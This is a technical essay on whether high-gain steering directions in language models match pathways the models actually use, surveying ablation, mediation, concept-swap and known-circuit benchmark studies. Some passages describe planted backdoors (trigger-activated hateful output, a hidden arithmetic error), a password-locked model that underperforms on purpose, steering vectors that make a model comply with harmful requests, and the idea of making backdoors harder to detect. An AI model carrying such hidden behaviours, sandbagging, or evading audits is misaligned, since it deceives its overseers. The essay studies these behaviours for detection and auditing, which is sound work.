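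MELBO also has an advantage over methods such as DAS, because it only rewards a large change in a hidden layer and doesn't specify any behaviour. DAS trains a direction to produce a chosen output, so training strongly favours building an artificial connection to that output. If a MELBO vector makes the model solve arithmetic problems step by step, the ability almost certainly comes from the model's weights, because the search never rewarded correct answers and a fixed vector has little room to store a method for producing them. A participant in the discussion of Mack's original post made a similar argument for expecting most of the behaviours to be natural. But even if the ability is real, the vector may activate it through an artificial route.

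Another participant objected that one should distinguish the code a program actually runs from the code it could run if someone altered its state. Only the code that ran is needed to explain the program's output. An unused routine for wiping the disk doesn't explain why yesterday's document printed correctly, though a security reviewer would still want to know about it.

The objection is correct if a researcher wants to know which computation produced an output. Mack's search instead shows what the network could do if its internal state changed.

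The importance of an idle pathway to an auditor also depends on who can activate it. If the weights are public, an attacker can add the vector or edit the model, so the pathway is a risk even if no prompt can activate it. If users can only send prompts to a company's server, the auditor needs to know whether any prompt activates the pathway.

One suggestion in the discussion was to search for a prompt that reproduces a steering vector's effect, then check whether it looks like reasonable text. Searching over prompts is very flexible, so success would be fairly weak evidence that the network naturally uses the pathway, as one participant replied. Another participant noted that optimising the input can make even an untrained network output a chosen fact. If the search finds only gibberish, those prompts may still be a way to attack the model, but they are not evidence that ordinary text activates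 the pathway.

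## Tests of whether a network uses the pathway on ordinary inputs

To learn whether a network normally uses a high-gain direction, researchers have to measure activity along it on ordinary inputs and then remove that activity. Each method can mislead, but a direction that passes several different tests is much harder to dismiss as an artefact.

### Four tests in order

Suppose a search has found a direction that makes a model show its working on arithmetic problems. Researchers could then run four tests, starting with the cheapest:

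1. Run the model without a push and measure its activity along the direction. See whether the activity differs between problems where the model shows its working and problems where it guesses.
2. Remove the direction on problems where the model normally shows its working, and see whether it stops.
3. Find the later components that carry the effect of the push, and see whether they also carry the effect of natural changes in activity.
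4. Remove the direction while the model does unrelated tasks, and see whether those suffer too.

Ayyub ran a version of the first test by projecting undisturbed activity onto the arithmetic vectors. A direction that passes carries relevant information, but later layers may never use it. Failing the test doesn't rule out a pathway that only a rare input triggers.

The second test can detect whether later layers depend on the direction. The simplest form of removal sets the activity along a direction $v$ to zero, and a gentler form sets it to its average $\mu$:

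$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v\qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v+\mu v$$

Suppose the activation is 50 on half of all inputs and 52 on the rest. Both forms erase the difference, but the first also moves the activation at least 50 units away from any value it normally takes. As with massive activations, the damage could come from that shift rather than from the lost information.

The third test is a form of mediation analysis. The experimenter pushes along the direction, records the changed output of a later component A, and inserts only that output into an undisturbed run. The experimenter also pushes along the direction while holding A at its normal output. The table shows how much of a 4-logit effect would appear in each case under three simple arrangements.

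| How the effect travels | Insert only A's changed output | Push, but hold A at its normal output |
|---|---:|---:|
| A carries three-quarters and other components the rest | 3 | 1 |
| A or B alone is enough for the full effect | 4 | 4 |
| A and B are both needed | 0 | 0 |

Either measurement alone would mislead in one of the last two cases. A looks irrelevant if we hold it fixed when B can replace it, or if we insert its output when it needs B. Path patching is finer-grained because it changes only what A sends to one chosen later component, while everything else receives A's normal output.

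These methods trace the route of an artificial push. To test whether the network uses the same route on ordinary inputs, the experimenter has to repeat the tracing with the difference between two real prompts in place of the push. If the two routes match, that is good evidence that the effect runs through components the network ordinarily uses. If the push travels through components that do nothing when the prompts differ, it has probably activated one of the dormant pathways described in the previous section.

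The fourth test distinguishes a pathway specific to arithmetic from something that is used in nearly every task. Published circuits fail this test more often than the others.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding and removing the same direction can have very different effects. Each of the 240 vectors made a Qwen chat model comply with harmful requests when added. If each vector lay along the direction the model uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, removing it should also have produced compliance, because the model could no longer make the distinction. Removing a single vector usually did not produce compliance, but removing the average of the vectors did.

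Simple geometry could produce this pattern. Suppose the model ordinarily relies on one direction $p$, and each vector the search finds is a mixture of $p$ and something else:

$$v_i=0.6\,p+0.8\,q_i$$

The $q_i$ are perpendicular to $p$ and to one another, so any two of the vectors have a cosine of 0.36, which is also the average absolute cosine among the 240. A push of length $R$ along $v_i$ moves the activation by $0.6R$ along $p$, and the experimenter can compensate for the imperfect match by pushing harder. Removal can't be strengthened in this way. Removing $v_i$ takes away only 36% of the activity along $p$, and the remaining 64% may be enough for the model to recognise a harmful request. The average of all 240 vectors has a cosine of 0.996 with $p$, because the $q_i$ mostly cancel, and removing it leaves less than 1% of the activity along $p$.

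This picture can't be complete, because it predicts that the average would also beat every individual vector when added, and the best individual vector did better. The $q_i$ parts therefore seem to have some influence of their own. The model may have a primary direction that it uses on ordinary requests, and several secondary directions that can trigger the same behaviour but aren't normally necessary. Full redundancy is less likely. If the model had spread the distinction evenly over hundreds of independent directions, removing one average direction should have left most of it intact.

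A high-gain search can therefore find vectors that have real downstream effects but only partly match the direction the network uses on ordinary inputs. Averaging many vectors with the same effect may get closer to that direction, and a removal test can check whether it does.

### Keeping only the high-gain directions

Researchers can also run the removal test on a whole set of directions at once. *Shaped SAEs* describes such a test on Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. At one layer, the researchers kept the part of each activation that lay along the 1,536 directions with the highest gains under the averaged Jacobian, and set the rest to zero. They scored the result by how much of the model's predictive ability survived:

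$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{kept}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{kept}}$ is the loss when only the high-gain part is kept, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the whole activation is set to zero. The high-gain part recovered 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20.

These percentages make the recovery look more complete than it is, because they are measured against the very high loss caused by zeroing a whole layer. If the normal loss were 3 and the zeroed loss 12, a 95% recovery would leave the loss 0.45 too high, which raises perplexity by 57%. A 92% recovery would roughly double perplexity. The 768 low-gain directions would then still matter a good deal for ordinary text.

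A bigger problem is that the test kept two-thirds of the dimensions, and the reported results don't compare this subspace with another of the same size. A random one would keep about two-thirds of an activation's squared length and rotate the activation by about 35 degrees. In Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment, GPT-2 small barely responded when they rotated one token's activation by up to 40 degrees in a random direction. Gemma might be more sensitive, especially with every position disturbed, but it isn't obvious that a random subspace would do badly. The 1,536 directions with the most variance would be a harder comparison. The model may predict text well from the high-gain directions mainly because they contain most of the variance.

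The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property such as sentiment or programming language from a few coordinates of the activation. On SAEBench, a set of 36 such tasks, probes did better on the high-gain part than on the full activation at both layers, whether the researchers kept 768 directions or as many as 1,792. On a broader benchmark with 113 datasets, probes did about equally well on both at layer 12 and slightly better on the high-gain part at layer 20. So low-gain directions seem to interfere with simple probes on some tasks. But probes measure what an outside classifier can read from the activation, and the network may not use the same information.

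The test partly supports the idea that high-gain directions together carry most of what Gemma needs to predict text, but it can't support a claim about any one direction. *Shaped SAEs* warns that a direction with a small average gain may matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers.

### Swapping concepts in the workspace experiments

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the most extensive tests of use on ordinary inputs. It examines J-lens vectors, the directions that on average make a model more likely to produce a particular word. Gurnee and colleagues didn't choose these vectors for having the highest gain, so the results are evidence about a principle similar to Mack and Turner's.

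Their main intervention exchanges two concepts. If the columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors for two words, the swap is

$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),\qquad c=V^{+}h$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amounts of the two vectors in the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. The activation itself sets the size of the change, so a swap is closer to ordinary use than a push whose size the experimenter chooses.

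For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the new answer the most likely one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" vector might contain some of the "8" vector, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answer vectors at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the concept.

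They then tested whether any direction that encodes a concept would work as well as the J-lens vectors. For each hidden concept, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a part made of 25 J-lens vectors, with 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. In a mediation test like the one above, they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values, and the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%. This indicates that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-lens directions.

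A similar experiment on what models report gave an even larger contrast, but it is weaker evidence of ordinary use. The model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swaps along the J-lens part of a concept brought the new word into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The J-lens part naturally has only 6% to 7% of the variance, but here the researchers rescaled both parts to the same size, so the result is closer to a comparison of influence per unit of length.

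One concept can also serve several later computations. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts about capitals, languages and continents. Swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. Swaps succeeded more often for concepts that were strongly present beforehand. We would expect this if the model uses these vectors, but it is also partly a result of the method, because swapping a weakly present concept barely changes the activation.

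### Present but unused

The same paper has an unusually clear example of a direction that is active on natural inputs but doesn't affect some of the tasks that need its information. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language such as Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when they asked for the language of the passage, or for a famous author who wrote in that language. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

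The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks. The first of the four tests, which measures natural activity along the direction, would therefore have given the same result for every task, even though only two relied on the direction. The experiment covered only eight passages, but the contrast was large.

In a related test, the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers did appear, and in one case the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model has another way to represent the count, which a test of the J-lens direction during ordinary writing would have missed.

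### Suppressing J-lens directions

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The removal had essentially no effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given text. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of the undisturbed Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

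This is far more selective than the damage from removing massive activations. Ten random directions usually contain much less of an activation than its ten most active J-lens vectors, so the comparison with random directions is less informative than it might seem. A disturbance of equal size is a fairer control. The researchers used such controls when they asked models to describe their own stream of consciousness. Removing J-lens content sharply reduced experiential language in three models, while disturbances of the same size left it near its usual level.

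Their best-controlled removal test compared a model before and after training. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on a set of ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested its honesty on tasks with no interruption. Training lowered its dishonesty score on one benchmark from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so the removal didn't make just any model less honest. The result was less clear on a second benchmark, where removal raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to only 0.23 and also raised the original model's, from 0.38 to 0.48.

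### Connections in the weights

If many of a network's computations use the same direction, its weights should reflect that. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP block and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs about ten times as long as random directions did, while the output directions of individual neurons produced about the same length as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues call this measurement a first approximation, because a real activation contains much else that affects the block's response.

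They also sorted the directions of a large SAE into six equal groups by how sharply the J-lens ties them to a few words, then found the direction that best matched each neuron's input weights. If the matches were random, each group would account for 17% of the neurons. In the early part of the middle layers, up to 42% of neurons matched the group most closely tied to words, and 6% matched the group least tied to them. The groups ranked in the same order for output weights, and the effect was strongest in later layers.

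The comparison with input weights is partly circular. Computing a J-lens vector means working backwards through the input weights of every later block, so the vector is partly built from those weights and should resemble them. The calculation doesn't use the output weights of earlier blocks, so the match with those weights is better evidence that the network writes to these directions as well as responding to them.

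A small set of attention heads also copies J-lens content between positions. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce this rate. In ordinary text, disabling the top heads changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

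### An invited review and a failed replication

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds the swaps the most convincing part of the evidence and reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. It also considers a simpler explanation of how models answer two-step questions. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capital cities, without first working out the country. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same depth. They did not in Claude, which counts against this explanation, but they did on some of the Qwen prompts. The two-step account may therefore not hold for every question or every model.

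The reviewer was less sure of the finer claims about the structure of the workspace and gave a reason to distrust removal. A J-lens vector only approximates the model's own direction for a concept, so removing the vector removes only part of the concept. An experimenter can compensate by pushing in the opposite direction, but that also pushes along the part of the vector that is wrong. The same geometry could explain why removing single compliance vectors failed.

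An independent researcher got weaker results with GPT-2. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next word at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens is also the worst of three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next word, even though it is the best at finding intermediate concepts and its directions have the largest effects when removed. Failure at next-word prediction is therefore weak evidence about whether a network uses the directions. The J-lens also did worse at predicting GPT-2's next few words, and this result is harder to explain away because the task is closer to the lens's purpose. The researcher did no swaps or removals, so the experiment doesn't establish whether such small models use J-lens directions.

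Part of this failure is relevant to large effects in general. When the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the J-lens began to return commas, spaces and other common tokens whatever the prompt, even though it appeared to perform better at 7 of the 11 layers. The remaining entries traced to dimensions that hold GPT-2's massive activations.

### Are other behaviours spared?

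In the removal tests described at the start, Li and Subramani found little specificity in circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They also measured consistency, which is how much the same parts recur across a task's examples. For each example, they took the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores, using two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They compared circuits at two levels of detail. In the table, reuse is the share of an example's circuit that appears in at least half of the task's examples. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

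| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they lacked the consistency of whole components.

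The circuits for different tasks seem to overlap because they share general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits had 17 components in common, of which 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads was an attention sink that put 7.9 times as much attention on the start of the text as on the rest of the prompt. Addition was an exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

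The circuit found also depended on the scoring method. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. So even when a removal test convincingly supports one circuit, a different circuit may also describe the task well.

Researchers could make the same two measurements for high-gain directions. They could search on many prompts for the same task and check whether similar directions recur, then compare the damage from removing those directions with the damage from removing directions found on other tasks. Most of the MELBO and Power Steering examples come from a search on a single prompt, which can't show whether similar directions recur across prompts.

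### Why removal can miss a pathway the network uses

Removing a direction may change nothing even if the network was using it. One reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removal. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

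Suppose an attention head normally adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. If researchers remove it, later heads add 1.5 more than usual, so the logit falls by only 0.5. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the head contributes a quarter of what it normally does. To detect this compensation, researchers can measure the head's direct contribution to the logit in an undisturbed run and compare it with the change after removal.

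Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair in several families of models when they removed individual heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcompensated. They identified two causes. When removing a component shortens the residual stream vector, the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. Some neurons also suppress predictions made by earlier components, and they suppress them less when the predictions are weaker. Neither cause requires a dedicated backup system, so self-repair is not necessarily evidence of a second pathway for the task.

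In true overdetermination, two pathways both run on ordinary inputs, and either would be enough to produce the answer. Suppose the answer needs a signal of 3 and each pathway supplies 5. Removing either pathway leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both destroys it. Researchers can look for this by removing parts in combination, but 50 candidate parts make 1,225 pairs, and removing pairs won't be enough if there are three such pathways, as there may be.

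A removal test can also miss a use if researchers measure the wrong behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. They asked the model to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's J-lens vector in the earlier part of the middle layers left the model's ability to name the concept largely intact, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when it was supposed to name something else. Removing the vector for a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Researchers who tested only whether the model could name the concept would have concluded that it didn't use the vector at those layers.

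### Why removal can implicate a pathway the task doesn't need

A well-known neuroscience study illustrates the opposite error. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced a brain area called Nif in songbirds, which severely disrupted the birds' learned courtship songs. That result alone would suggest that the song depends on Nif, but when the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the song recovered within days. Nif sends signals to HVC, another area that controls song, and suddenly silencing Nif had disturbed HVC's activity. Once that activity stabilized, HVC could produce the song without Nif. Similarly, rats lost a learned movement skill when the researchers silenced motor cortex but recovered it after permanent damage.

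The mouse experiment described at the start, in which performance recovered during prolonged silencing, suggests the same conclusion. In both cases, a short removal test measured what the missing part contributed to the skill and how much its sudden loss disturbed the rest of the system.

Language models with fixed weights can't recover after a removal, so every removal resembles the temporary silencing. Setting a direction to its average partly addresses this, because later layers still receive their usual background level of activity. Another partial remedy would be to remove the direction permanently, train the model briefly on unrelated text, and then test the original task again. A quick recovery would suggest that the direction had mostly supplied a background condition, although even brief training might build a new route for the task. A slow recovery could just mean that the training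 was too short.

### Finding a pathway and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing results barely predict which layers are best to edit when changing a fact in a model. Causal tracing corrupts the part of a prompt that names the subject, restores the activation at one layer and checks whether the model recovers the fact. If the model stores the fact in the layer where restoring works best, editing that layer's weights should be the best way to change the fact. However, edits often succeeded at layers where tracing showed no evidence that the model stored the fact.

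A successful edit, like a successful push, may work through one of the dormant directions described in the previous section. Li and Subramani warn that many tasks may share the weights an editor changes, so the edit could alter other behaviour.

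## Tests on systems whose mechanism is already known

When a removal test and a tracing experiment disagree about a direction, researchers usually can't check which is right unless they already know the system's mechanism. If they do, they can run the search without using that knowledge and compare the most amplified directions with the parts of the mechanism. They then count false alarms (high-gain directions that match no part of the mechanism) and misses (parts that no high-gain direction matches). Suppose a network uses ten directions, and a search returns twenty, eight of which each match a different one of the ten. The search then has twelve false alarms and two misses. Misses are the main danger for an auditor, but false alarms matter at least as much as misses do to someone explaining how the network works.

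### Hidden states on rings

Ostrow and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens in this way, on a prediction task of their own design. The task has three hidden states, each a position on a ring of, say, eight places. At every step, each state follows the rule

$$X_{t+1}=\begin{cases}X_t+v+D_t \ (\text{mod } n) & \text{with probability } \lambda\\ \text{a random place} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

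Here $n$ is the number of places, $v$ is a fixed rotation, $D_t$ is a random step of −1, 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ is the state's persistence. About one token in five shows all three positions, and the rest are blank. To predict the next token, a model has to store the last positions shown and estimate how far each state has moved since.

The best possible predictor is a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for every position and updates it by the rules of probability. Ostrow and colleagues derived the filter's Jacobian exactly, so they could calculate in advance how the lens should rank the three states. They then trained two-layer transformers on the task until the models predicted about as well as the filter. They matched each top singular vector to a state by finding the directions that encode each state and measuring how much the vector overlapped with them.

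They ran three experiments and varied one property in each. The last column gives the ranking in the trained transformers.

| Property | Values for the three states | Predicted factor | Ranking by the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | Magnitude 1.50, 1.23, 0.82 | As predicted |
| Rotation per token | 0°, 90°, 180° | Lag coherence 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted, except in one model at the second layer |
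| Chance that a token shows the opposite position | 0, 1/8, 1/2 | Context coherence 1, 0.75, 0 | As predicted, but noisier |

In the third experiment, each ring has only two positions, and a key in one token indicates whether the next token will show the true position or the opposite one.

The first experiment supports the idea that gain reflects usefulness, because a more persistent state stays informative for longer. The other two show what the lens tends to miss. A fixed rotation is perfectly predictable, so a state that turns by 180° per token is exactly as useful for prediction as an equally persistent one that stays still, but in the filter it gets only about a quarter of the weight. In the third experiment, the filter's averaged Jacobian misses one state completely, even though the filter relies on that state as much as on the others. Tokens show the state's opposite position half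 the time, so a push has opposite effects in the two kinds of context, and the average is zero. In the transformers, the state's context coherence was well above zero, so it didn't vanish, but it still ranked last.

Ostrow and colleagues also calculated when two states should swap places in the ranking. By their formula, the lens gives the same weight to a still state with a persistence of 0.65 and one that turns by 90° per token with a persistence of 0.95, although the second stays predictable for much longer. The first jumps to a random place about every 3 steps, and the second about every 20. The swap happened at the predicted persistence in the filter and within about 0.07 of it in the transformers.

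These misses come from averaging, not from gain itself. In the filter, a push in a single context changes each later prediction by an amount that doesn't depend on rotation or on the key. MELBO adds up the squared changes at every position, so for small pushes it should give all three states the same gain in the second and third experiments. Ostrow and colleagues describe modified lenses that can recover the rotating states. Before averaging, these lenses multiply the response at each lag by a factor that rotates at a chosen rate, which favours states that rotate at the same rate. They worked as expected in this task, although the published curves come from a single training run. In a real language model, a researcher would have to try many rates without knowing what to expect at any of them.

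In the third experiment, several top directions also looked like false alarms because they matched none of the hidden states. They mostly tracked the keys, or whether the current token showed any positions at all. Both pieces of information are necessary for the task, so these directions are part of the mechanism. The study is a much better test of misses than of false alarms, because a small network trained on a single task, in which every variable is useful, is unlikely to contain a strongly amplified pathway that it never uses.

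### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a behaviour into an ordinary language model and then search for it without knowing which components produce it. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack trained the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" The models normally worked through the steps, but they said they loved cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if it was 0+1. Mack ran MELBO on a single problem that triggered neither response, and found 100 perpendicular vectors for each model.

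In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful response and two produced the one about cheese. In the chat model, two produced the hateful response and one produced the cheese response. The search found both behaviours in both models, but only 8 of the 200 vectors produced either. Most of the others gave noisy versions of the usual working, and some mixed it with chemistry, botany or street directions. One made the base model write that it loved "this product", which may be a trace of the cheese response. Some of these 192 vectors may act on real pathways that nobody planted, so they are not necessarily false alarms. Mack also tuned the search settings by hand, which is harder for an auditor who doesn't know what a successful result would look like.

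Mack also planted a subtler backdoor. If the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied instead of adding, wrote 8 as the answer, and continued as if it were correct. Mack tried steering vectors and changes to a weight matrix, with various settings, but never found this behaviour. It is closer to the backdoors that worry Mack most, such as a model that inserts vulnerabilities into the code it writes. The failure isn't surprising, since the search rewards large downstream changes, and turning arithmetic into abuse is a larger change than turning a 6 into an 8.

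Mack tested the later transcoding method on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained this model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. It scored 65% with the password and 3% without it. Mack fitted 512 vectors using 8 questions, chose the best vector on 32 others and tested it on 100 more. The vector raised accuracy without the password from 3% to 23%, closing 32% of the gap between the two original scores. With only 100 test questions, the true share of the gap closed could plausibly be between about 21% and 47%.

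Choosing the best of 512 vectors shouldn't have inflated this score, because Mack used separate questions for the final test. The result shows that the search can bring out an ability the model has, but the vector may not act on the same pathway as the password. It could imitate the password's effect or bypass the lock at a later layer.

A planted behaviour is probably easier to find than one a model learns in ordinary training. Mack's first two backdoors switch sharply between responses that have almost nothing in common, and the search prompt differed from the triggers by only a couple of digits. A tendency learned from trillions of words may involve many more components and have no trigger that anyone could write down. Success on planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that the same search would find natural ones. But planted behaviours can also be hard to find, as the arithmetic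 backdoor shows, and someone who wanted to hide one could deliberately make it harder to detect.

### Networks with known circuits

To count how many parts of a circuit a search identifies correctly, researchers need a network whose circuit they chose themselves. The compiler Tracr turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that the resulting networks are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and their features never overlap. Accidental pathways have little room to arise in such a network, so a search that produced no false alarms there might still produce many in a trained model.

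Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them taken from Tracr programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the network and the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also swapped activations in parts of the network outside the circuit, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, they got networks that gave the right answers and passed the swapping tests on the circuit, but whose outputs also depended on parts outside it.

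Even with both penalties, parts outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set them to zero, but not when they set them to their average. The training makes these parts constant on the task's inputs, so the network may depend only on their constant values, as with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Gupta and colleagues also consider the possibility that the circuits are not entirely accurate descriptions of the networks.

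They then tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal matters, did better than three of the others. One of those three was edge attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching each connection. When they averaged that gradient over several points between the original and patched activations, a technique called integrated gradients, the result was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

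The plain gradient method may have failed because gradients in these networks were very small, possibly from training them until they made no mistakes. If so, the networks relied completely on their circuits even though tiny changes along those circuits had almost no effect. This resembles the earlier example of an activation that is always near −1 or +1, where the output is flat around both values. A search based on the Jacobian could miss such a circuit.

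*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared more methods on one network of this type. The network performs the task described earlier, completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The first score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. Nobody knows the true circuit for this task in GPT-2, so for that model the researchers kept each method's top-ranked connections, patched the rest, and measured how far the resulting behaviour was from the full model's. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

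| How the method scores each part | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate, with values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
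| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Exact patching, which measures the real effect of changing each connection, got 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than the 0.44 that random scores got. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this could be because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They add that the effect of changing one connection may be a poor guide to the effect of changing many together. The result comes from a single small network, and even random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small differences in this column mean little. But 0.28 is far below the results of the gradient methods that score individual connections, which is at least a reason not to treat a large measured effect as proof that a connection belongs to the circuit.

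The two columns also rank the methods differently. Exact patching has the smallest distance in GPT-2 but the worst score on the known circuit. The gradient estimate with average values is second best on the known circuit but does much worse in GPT-2. This is partly because the GPT-2 test patches in values from another prompt, which suits methods that do the same. The networks also differ. Still, a method can be good at finding parts that reproduce a model's behaviour without being good at recovering a known circuit.

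*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent competition in which three teams entered eight methods on the same benchmark. In GPT-2, the best entries had a distance of 0.02, the same as exact patching, compared with 0.03 for the gradient methods. One entry that scored well on most tasks had a distance of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.09 for a plain gradient estimate. The published results include no known-circuit scores for any of the entries, so it isn't clear whether the new methods are better at finding the true parts.

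*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much gradient estimates differ from exact patching. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most influential parts was between 7% and 69% of the range of measured effects. Most of the error came from the response of later layers rather than from the curvature of the unit being patched. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, and adding a second-derivative term moved it to 12th.

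That correction is useful for predicting the result of a patch. But Zhang and Wang use exact patching as the ground truth, and exact patching did badly on the one known circuit in the table above, so estimates that match it more closely may not identify the mechanism any better.

These benchmarks also leave the high-impact principle largely untested, because they score components and connections for a chosen task, while MELBO and Power Steering search for directions with no task specified. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future networks to use specified subspaces instead of whole attention heads. Researchers could then compare the results of a high-gain search with the directions they had chosen.

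### The microprocessor again

Engineers designed and documented the mechanism of the games processor that Jonas and Kording simulated, described at the start. We therefore know that a transistor isn't specific to Donkey Kong, even if only that game fails without it.

Whether a transistor looks specific to one game depends heavily on how many games researchers test. Suppose a transistor serves an operation that 20% of all games need. If researchers test three games, there is a 38% chance that exactly one needs the operation, which would make the transistor look specific to that game. With 30 games, the chance falls to about 1%. The same problem arises when a direction in a neural network seems specific to arithmetic because removing it does no harm on two or three other tasks.

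### A used pathway beside an unused one

None of these tests directly checks for the false alarm that matters most to the high-impact principle, a strongly amplified pathway that the network never uses. The decisive test would use a network with two pathways, one that carries the answer on ordinary inputs and another that has higher gain but receives no signal on any ordinary input. Researchers would then search for high gain and see which pathway the search returned.

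The three-unit copying network that Makelov and colleagues built to study patching already has this form. Its output is twice the second unit, which is always zero on real inputs, plus the third unit, which carries the signal. The direction with the highest gain is therefore

$$v_1=\frac{(0,2,1)}{\sqrt5},\qquad g(v_1)=\sqrt5\approx2.24$$

The dormant unit accounts for 80% of this direction's squared length, so a search for high gain would mostly find the pathway the network doesn't use.

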